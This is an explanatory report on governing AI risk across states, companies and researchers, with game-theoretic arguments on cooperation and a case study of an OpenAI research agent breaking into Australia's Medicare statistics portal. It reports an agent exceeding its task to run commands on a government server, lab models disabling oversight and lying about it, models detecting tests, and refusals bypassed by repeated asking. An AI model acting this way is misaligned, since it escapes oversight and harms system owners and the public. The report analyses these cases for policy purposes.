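# Governing AI risk across countries, institutions and the researchers who build the systems

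## The risks, the actors and the kinds of rules

AI governance consists of the laws, international agreements, technical standards and professional norms intended to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It became a regular subject of diplomacy only recently. UNESCO's member states agreed on ethical principles for AI in 2021, and the United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Much of the debate since then has been about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write text, produce software or operate a computer rather than perform one fixed task. The companies that train the most capable of these models are called frontier developers.

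People in the field disagree about who has to take part in reducing the risks: a few powerful states, all states, the companies, or some mixture. They also disagree about what anyone can ask of the researchers and engineers who do the technical work, and what protection they should have when they object.

### The risks and the evidence for them

Three risks matter here. A person may misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. A system may act outside its operators' instructions. People may also lose control of a system, with no realistic way of regaining control.

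The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the usual reference for the state of the evidence. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the series, and its first edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contribute. The team has full discretion over the text and makes no policy recommendations. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated members to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The list of nations includes China but not the United States. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the draft.

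The evidence is firmest on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use AI in their operations. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. It is less clear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall, because better detection could also explain the observed increase.

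Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. Systems still issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. The finding predates every model released in 2026, so it doesn't establish what current systems can do.

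The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice. That does not establish that the models would help, and studies of how far AI helps with actual weapons development are rare, expensive and legally difficult. Commentators sometimes miss this distinction. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), for example, reports the finding as a flat statement that current systems can already help non-experts design dangerous agents.

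Most of the evidence about systems that act outside their instructions comes from laboratory work. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about it. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. This makes tests less reliable, because a model that behaves differently when tested may have dangerous capabilities that its developer never sees.

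Loss of control is the most disputed danger. It would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and has enough access to the outside world to succeed. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities. Some experts consider even human extinction plausible in the future, while others expect that systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating.

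A second international assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, reaches a similar ordering. It finds that misuse and risks to critical systems already cause considerable harm, whereas the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the Beijing project and also reviewed the Bengio text, and several other people worked on both.

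### Who builds frontier systems

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of frontier developers small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its table up to May 2026, every model scoring above 155 came from one of four American companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Models from the other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored slightly lower.

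The developers also differ in how they release their models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Most American frontier developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish theirs for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models. But OpenAI and Google have also released smaller open-weight models, and Alibaba, which is Chinese, keeps the weights of some of its stronger models private.

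Open-weight models trail the best closed models by several months. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three in its October 2025 analysis. The lag appears to be longer for hacking skills. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models from early and mid 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the upper end of that range on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. On short, separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months older. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months for GLM-5.3, as of October 2026.

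These numbers can't establish a trend because they come from different tests. AISI also cautions that its comparison covers closed models only up to February 2026. Two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed, and nobody yet knew how soon open models would match them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found a substantial gap. It rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In July, the two institutes reached a similar verdict on Moonshot's next model in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

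The lag matters for rules because a developer cannot take back an open-weight release. Users can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private machines where no one monitors them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when the testers asked again a few times. Open weights also have benefits, including private use, cheap access and research that needs the weights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach of its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Still, if the present lag holds, a rule that covers only the makers of closed models would keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for perhaps half a year.

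### Three levels of rule

Rules about AI can bind states, organisations or individuals. Rules at these three levels differ in who writes them, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone breaks them.

| Whom the rule binds | Who makes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Governments, by treaty or joint declaration | Other governments, or an inspectorate that they set up together | Protest, retaliation or sanctions; after a mere declaration, often nothing |
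| Organisations (companies, laboratories, universities) | Legislatures and regulators, or the organisation itself by a public promise | A regulator or outside auditor; for a promise, often only the organisation itself | Fines or a ban on the product under a law; bad publicity after a broken promise |
| Individual researchers and engineers | Professional bodies, conferences, funders, universities and employers; sometimes legislatures | Reviewers, ethics committees and managers; courts where a law applies | Rejection of a paper, or loss of a grant, a membership or a job; seldom a legal penalty |

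The weak point of rules between states is checking compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. AI has no equivalent agency, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed one in 2023 and again in February 2026. A more modest arrangement is incident notification, a duty or agreement to tell another party when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Even within countries this is uncommon. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

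National rules on companies have more force, but only inside the country that makes them. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked such images only in the places where they were illegal. The commentary in Just Security attributes this to the lack of any channel for a joint response. That is an advocate's reading, but the events do show that one regulator can do little about users in another country. A company can also deliberately move an activity to wherever the rules are weakest, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage.

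Voluntary promises by companies have a different weakness. A developer that delays a release for more testing bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. But much of the harm from an unsafe release would fall on other people, which economists call an externality. All developers might accept the precaution if the others did, but each gains by skipping it. This is a collective action problem, and it also arises between states.

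Individuals are subject to looser rules. In a code of ethics, a professional body or conference states how its members or authors should act. In an ethics review, people other than the authors examine a project or paper for possible harm. The most established form is review by an institutional review board, a committee that US rules require for much research on human participants. The board is there to protect those participants, so its review does not cover most of the harm that a finished AI system might do to everyone else.

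### Who takes part, and what binds

A few terms describe how wide an arrangement is:

- A *multilateral* arrangement is open to many states, which decide on it together. An example is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, with 193 member states behind it.
- A *minilateral* one is limited to the few states that its founders think matter most, as with the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued in 2023.
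- A *multi-stakeholder* one gives companies, researchers and civil society a part alongside public bodies. The World Internet Conference's AI safety programme, for instance, includes Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University and a regional office of UNESCO.

Rules also differ in whether they are legally binding. Soft law consists of written commitments that no court or regulator can enforce, such as the safety promises that seven leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Binding law carries legal consequences, such as the fines in the European Union's AI Act. The number of countries taking part does not determine whether a rule is binding. The UNESCO recommendation covers most of the world but is soft law, while China's binding rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, come from one government.

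Soft law can also leave gaps that its drafters did not have to justify to a legislature. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that a new voluntary White House scheme reviewed certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently did not cover open ones.

Few analysts expect a single world body to take over all AI governance. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecasts a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with no one in charge of the whole. It can grow without waiting for a treaty, but its drawbacks are gaps, duplication and the freedom of dissatisfied states to turn to a friendlier forum.

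### A researcher's duties and a researcher's rights

Rules for individuals can be duties or rights, which are easy to confuse. A duty may require a researcher to refrain from an experiment, assess the harm her work could do, disclose that assessment to readers, or report a danger to someone who can act on it. A right protects her from punishment if she chooses to refuse a task or speak about a danger.

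Suppose an engineer discovers during testing that a model can evade its monitoring, but her managers intend to release it anyway. A duty to report would require her to speak up, whereas a right to speak would forbid her employer from dismissing her for doing so. The right works only if someone can enforce that prohibition. The main instrument for this is whistleblower protection, meaning law that forbids punishing employees for reporting danger or wrongdoing.

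An engineer who must report but has no protection risks her career, and perhaps a lawsuit if she has signed a confidentiality agreement. If she is protected but has no duty to report, the decision is left to her conscience, and a colleague who saw the same test result may keep quiet without breaking any rule.

The duties also differ in how easy they are to check. An editor can see whether a paper contains a statement about possible harms, but not whether any thought went into it. A promise to refrain from an experiment is harder to verify, particularly inside a company that does not publish its work. The right to refuse a task has limited effect, because the employer can usually give the task to someone else.

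## The case for involving many countries and many actors, and the case against

The case for wide participation begins with the harm a dangerous AI system can do outside the country that built it. If the harm stayed within that country, each government could choose its own safety rules and live with the results. Australia experienced a small and unusually well-documented example of cross-border harm in 2026.

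### The Medicare portal breach

Early on Friday 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models.

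Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the server for Medicare's statistics portal carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

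| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing past agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | Still only OpenAI |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | The agency's security team |
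| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, rates its impact as low and takes the portal offline | Agency executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17–18 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister and her advisers | The minister for government services |
| 19 September | The minister's staff alert other offices | The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
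| 24 September | The government announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach before telling anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have given notice much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary of press coverage, reports that the deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice.

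Australia caused some of the delay itself, because the news took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Australia could close the portal, complain to Altman and change its own law, but punishing OpenAI was harder. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. A lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* said that an agent has no legal personality and cannot hold intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge by the company. The United States was in a better position to look inside OpenAI, but earlier in September Tyler Johnston,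 who founded the watchdog Midas Project, had told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far did not cover incidents of this kind with OpenAI's agents.

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes penalties for companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report security incidents quickly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. It intends to put the standards before parliament in 2027.

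The direct damage was minor, as Albanese said, so the episode is poor evidence about catastrophes, but it is better evidence about information and jurisdiction. Australia learned of an intrusion on its own server because a foreign company chose to disclose it, and it had no obvious response under its existing law. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

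### Five arguments for wide participation

The simplest argument for involving many countries is that a system a company builds or runs in one country can do damage in others. A government that counts only the damage at home will accept weaker safeguards than it would if it counted all of it, so the other countries at risk need some influence over those safeguards. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, that no country can escape the risks or contain them alone.

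Their figures give the argument limited support. They report that an OECD monitor documented about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so greater press attention may explain part of the rise, and the totals do not show how many incidents crossed a border. They also cite 11,079 cyberattacks and similar incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in a year, but only 322 of these, about 3%, affected more than one member state. On this evidence, most harm from computers is local, and the argument applies only to the remaining minority of cases, which could include the worst ones.

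A second argument is that rivalry makes expensive safeguards a collective action problem. Competitors expect that whoever builds the most capable system first will gain a large commercial or military advantage, so all the serious ones have to accept the safeguards together. This supports including every competitor, which is a much smaller group than all countries.

The third argument rests on regulatory arbitrage. If companies can escape a rule by moving an activity, the rule has to cover everywhere the activity could realistically go. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the activity can move. Few countries could host the training of a frontier model at short notice, because it takes huge data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers. Modifying an open-weight model or running a service on rented computers is far easier to move. Governments do compete for the large projects,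 though. Australia is encouraging AI companies to train models there, partly because it believes this would give its authorities more access to the companies and influence over them.

The argument for including companies is that they have most of the knowledge about what AI systems can do, which is needed to write and enforce sensible rules. States have the power to compel compliance, so neither can govern AI without the other. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) illustrate the imbalance in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its new AI institute, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Regulators mostly lack the computers and specialists to test frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant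 voluntarily.

The Medicare case fits this pattern, since OpenAI had the records of what its agent did and Australia had authority over the server. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds cloud providers and critical infrastructure operators to the parties with relevant information or authority, and points out that no single actor has authority across all of these domains.

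The last argument is moral. People whom a decision exposes to serious risk have a claim to a say in it. Decisions about frontier AI expose people in many countries who cannot vote where the developers are based, so those people or their representatives should have a part in the decisions. Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken strictly, it would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. A weaker version, which is easier to defend, entitles people exposed to a risk to information about it, a hearing and some remedy if it materialises. That version would have given Australia a right to prompt notice in August, but not a veto over OpenAI's research.

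### How many countries it takes

A country has less reason to keep a safeguard when more countries share the harm from cutting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country gains 10 by cutting a safeguard, and that the cut causes expected harm of 40, spread equally over *n* countries. The country bears 40/*n* of the harm itself, so it will cut the safeguard whenever 10 is more than 40/*n*, which is true when there are more than four countries.

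With ten countries, a country that makes a cut gains 10 and bears 4 of the resulting harm, so it comes out 6 ahead. Every other country faces the same choice. If all ten cut, each gains 10 but bears 40, a tenth of the harm from all ten cuts. Each then has a net loss of 30, although none made a mistake given what the others were doing.

With two countries, each would bear 20 of the harm from cutting its own safeguard. That is more than the 10 it would gain, so it keeps the safeguard. But if a country values getting ahead of its rival at an extra 12, its gain from cutting rises to 22 and it cuts. If both cut, neither gets ahead or gains the extra 12, and each loses 30 overall, the same as in a world of ten indifferent countries.

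Some of the ten countries can make a start without the rest by agreeing to keep their safeguards. Each member gives up 10, and each safeguard that stays in place spares every country 4. With two members, each is spared only 8, which is less than it gives up. With three, each is spared 12 and comes out 2 ahead.

A fourth country does better by staying out. Joining would raise its benefit from 12 to 16, but it would give up 10, leaving it with 6. If it stays out, it gets the 12 for nothing. So the pact stalls at three members, while the other seven countries go on causing 280 of the original 400 in harm. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, derived results of this kind for environmental treaties in the 1990s. A wider pact needs different incentives. Staying out leaves a country 6 better off than joining, so a penalty of more than 6 would be enough, and losing access to the members'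 markets might be such a penalty.

How many countries an arrangement needs depends on who suffers the harm as well as who can cause it, and in reality AI developers are not spread evenly across countries. Suppose that ten countries share the harm but only two can build the systems. If both cut their safeguards, each gains 10 and bears 8, so each is better off by 2. The two therefore have no reason to make a pact with each other, even if they trust each other completely. The other eight countries lose 8 each, or 64 in total. A deal between the two builders would cover every country that needs to be bound, but the pressure to make one has to come from the other eight.

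Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) adds that global problems differ in kind, and that solving some of them depends on the weakest participant. Smallpox remained a threat everywhere until the last country, Somalia, eliminated it in 1977. Preventing the release of a dangerous open-weight model is similar, because one developer anywhere can undo the caution of all the rest. An arrangement to prevent such a release must cover everyone capable of making one.

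Other problems, such as carbon emissions, depend on the sum of efforts, so each reduction helps, whoever makes it. Repairing vulnerable software before attackers find the flaws is similar, and a partial coalition does good even if many countries stay away. A third kind depends on mutual restraint, where each party holds back only if the others do. Nuclear testing is the usual example, and a race to build more capable AI is another. The participants who matter here are the few able to race.

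*Racing to the Precipice*, written by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013, models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the system, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

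Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*. To overtake, the second team must drop its safety just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity to 0.25 raises safety to 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster to 20%. If the lead is at least *e*, the leader can take every precaution and stay ahead.

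More competitors increase the danger, since they tend to narrow the gap between the leading teams. If capabilities are random draws from a fixed range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range with two teams and an eleventh with ten. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Their model is crude, since it treats the race as winner-takes-all and every precaution as slowing a team down. Still, it helps distinguish between having more countries restrain the race and having more countries compete in it, which people often conflate.

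Real governments also don't know how much harm a given cut would cause. Mengesha draws on laboratory games about climate change, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players are unsure where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed and understand the stakes. Each player doubts that the others will contribute enough, and so contributes less. Nobody currently knows at what level of capability an AI system becomes uncontrollable, so AI resembles the games in which cooperation collapses.

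### Objections and replies

**A few states and firms suffice.** Only a handful of American and Chinese companies build models at or near the frontier. On this view, an agreement between Washington, Beijing and perhaps a dozen firms would cover nearly all the risk, and including another 190 governments would only add delay. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues accept part of this argument in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a 2025 Brookings commentary, writing that limits on military AI have to begin with the United States and China because no broader consensus is possible without them.

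The objection seems right for mutual restraint but weaker for the other kinds of problem. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a given capability soon spreads beyond the few who first had it. The two-builder calculation is a further difficulty for the objection, because an agreement among the few protects everyone else only if the few have a reason to care about them. In practice, that reason has to come from outside, through markets, diplomatic pressure or retaliation.

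**One large market can set rules for the rest.** Companies often follow EU standards worldwide because making one product for all markets is cheaper than making several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's ability to set such standards the "Brussels effect". If it worked for AI, a single determined regulator could do without a global forum. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the effect has yet to appear in AI. Many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from hard regulation or towards bilateral deals with Washington and Beijing. Companies can also easily vary their software by country, as xAI did with its restrictions on Grok.

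Australia is now also trying to use access to its market as leverage, though its market is much smaller. *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the country's planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there. Australia has some leverage beyond its customers, because in September OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with planned data centres that were awaiting government clearance (*Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health database*, Sowetan, 2026).

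But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal research system, not a product on sale in Australia, so a rule about products would not have covered it. To reach such systems, Australia would have to make market access depend on how a company behaves everywhere, which would provoke a dispute with the company's home government. The US government has already described other Australian technology rules as censorship. Several countries that set the same condition together would be harder to pressure than one, so Australia has a reason to seek partners even if it relies on market access.

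**Restraint hands the lead to a rival.** According to VOA, Donald Trump has made clear that he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China. VOA also cites Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If one side's restraint only changes who builds the dangerous system, that side gives up an advantage without reducing the risk.

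This is a good objection to restraint by one side alone. It is weaker against a mutual commitment, and how much weaker depends on whether each side can check the other. Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about such checks because China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The objection is weak against measures that don't reduce capability. For example, after their summit in September 2026, the same two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents to each other. The race model also suggests that a country with a comfortable lead can take more safety precautions than it may think, as long as it doesn't see its rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

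**Wide forums are slow and easily captured.** A body that decides by consensus can go only as far as its most reluctant member allows. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that UN talks on AI could sink to the lowest common denominator, as others have said the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact did. The United States also objects to a UN role in governing AI. As for capture, the technology industry reportedly increased its lobbying spending in Brussels by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

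The charge of slowness is fair. The charge of capture isn't specific to wide forums, since the Brussels figure concerns 27 countries rather than 193, and companies also help to write the EU's own code of practice for AI. A lobbyist also has fewer people to persuade in a narrow forum. The objection does support dividing the tasks. A body that includes nearly every state can collect evidence, hear from the countries at risk and spread technical standards, but it is a poor place to negotiate limits that two rivals must trust each other to keep.

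In the Chatham House paper published in March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues argue mainly that a binding agreement is out of reach before a crisis because of the main players' incentives, which better-designed summits would not change. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China won't accept the inspections that would make a treaty credible. Countries in the middle want investment and access to the technology, and fear losing both if rules are strict.

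A crisis might make international agreement on AI possible. It gives governments more to lose by doing nothing, weakens those who could block a decision, and briefly concentrates authority in a few hands. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance, and the Basel III rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues do not wish for a disaster, and they acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good rules, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They conclude that governments and companies should prepare now, with draft treaties, agreed red lines, back-channels between officials, and legal powers for AI safety institutes to act in an emergency.

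Countries have sometimes agreed to limits without a disaster first. In 1967, during the Cold War, the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there, though neither superpower badly wanted to. Countries adopted the ozone convention in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, but they did not agree to binding cuts until 1987. These cases suggest that countries can agree without a disaster when they have to give up little or when the first commitment is modest.

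The stronger reply accepts the theory but draws the opposite conclusion. Wilkinson and colleagues find that responses to a crisis work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and they could do so partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957. If the window for action after a crisis is short, the participants should be assembled before the crisis. For some risks, there may be no useful window at all, because an irreversible loss of control would not leave governments in a position to negotiate.

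The Medicare breach was a small crisis, and it partly supports the theory. Australia had plans for a regulator less than seven weeks after the breach became public. But the government had already committed to national AI standards in July, two months before it knew of the breach, so the breach sped up a plan that was already under way. The response was also national, although the problem crosses borders, and no other government is yet obliged to help enforce it.

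### Overlapping institutions instead of one central body

One group of analysts argues that many institutions with different members and different jobs will govern AI better than any single institution could, whether that is a world regulator or a small club. They go further than forecasting that such a patchwork will emerge anyway, because they also consider it desirable.

AI governance involves several tasks that need different participants. The Carnegie Endowment's paper lists four: building a shared scientific picture, setting standards, spreading the benefits to poorer countries, and protecting collective security. A scientific panel gains from wide membership, whereas talks on military uses may work only among a few participants. Technical standards need the companies' involvement. Carnegie Endowment also expects the institutions responsible for these tasks to begin with declarations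 and shared practices, some of which may later become law. Climate policy works roughly like this, through a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, and networks of cities and banks, none of which has authority over the others.

Kerry and colleagues compare the arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body. A loose set of organisations maintains its technical standards, and governments play a limited role. If one route fails, traffic takes another. They argue that several AI forums working in parallel can likewise survive the failure of any one of them, and that the overlap serves as a series of natural experiments in which some efforts succeed and others fail. They expect coalitions to grow outwards from a core of willing members. They also acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because the internet spread harmful material very efficiently and engineers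 had to add security long after the original design.

Zeng and colleagues see the present fragmentation as a weakness and propose a more centralised framework built around the United Nations. Carnegie Endowment would also give some tasks to bodies that every state can join, but the two disagree over whether one institution should have authority over the rest. A UN-centred design gives poorer countries a fixed place in decision-making, whereas a patchwork of institutions lets powerful states choose the forum that suits them. However, the proposal comes from a Beijing-based organisation and endorses the Chinese government's idea of a "shared future for humankind", which is unlikely to win it support from the US government.

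Barrett's distinction helps test the network view. Duplication does little damage where efforts add up, as in safety research or fixing software, but where the outcome depends on the weakest participant, a gap between two institutions can be as bad as having no institution. The Carnegie Endowment itself treats cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers left its governance extremely fragmented.

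The Medicare breach exposed a gap of this sort on a small scale. Australia had an AI Safety Institute, a cyber security coordinator and an intelligence agency that deals with intrusions. OpenAI instead sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days later. Nobody had settled in advance which institution a foreign developer should call.

Mengesha proposes a remedy that needs no central regulator. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans with a public authority, committing to specific steps and resources if a given event occurs. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. A company that ignored its own plan could forfeit a bond.

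Mengesha's registry does not have to conflict with the race model, in which teams that know more about each other take greater risks. The dangerous knowledge in that model is about capability, meaning how far ahead or behind a rival is, while the registry would record what each party intends to do when something goes wrong. A government could publish those plans widely and still keep information about its capabilities to itself.

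## The United Nations scientific panel and global dialogue

The United Nations, where all 193 member states have a place, has the widest arrangement for AI governance so far. It consists of a panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence about AI for governments, and a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss what to do about it. Neither can make rules, inspect a company or punish anyone.

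UN members promised to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology adopted in September 2024. An advisory group set up by Secretary-General António Guterres had already recommended the panel. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

### What the two bodies may do

Under the UN General Assembly's resolution on the two bodies, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the main task of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to publish a required annual report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. It does no experiments of its own, and the resolution gives it no right to see a company's models or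 records.

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel can tell governments that a type of safeguard often fails, but it is not supposed to tell them which law to pass. Neither the panel nor the dialogue may cover military AI, including autonomous weapons. The panel has also excluded the military aspects of chemical and biological weapons.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution sets a more ambitious goal only for the second session, whose co-chairs must hold talks among governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital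 Compact in September 2027.

The General Assembly gave the two bodies no budget of their own. They depend on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic body, supported the panel's work on its first report.

### Choosing the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres drew up a single list for the General Assembly to appoint. He had to consider expertise, region and gender. He could not include UN employees or more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.

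The United States and China each have two members on the panel, the maximum. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report. The panel relies on that report for several of its main points, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

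Nationality is only a rough guide to a member's interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members who work mainly for large American technology firms. Its author, Tony Oweke, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The cap on affiliation applies to each employer separately, so it does not limit the industry's total share of seats.

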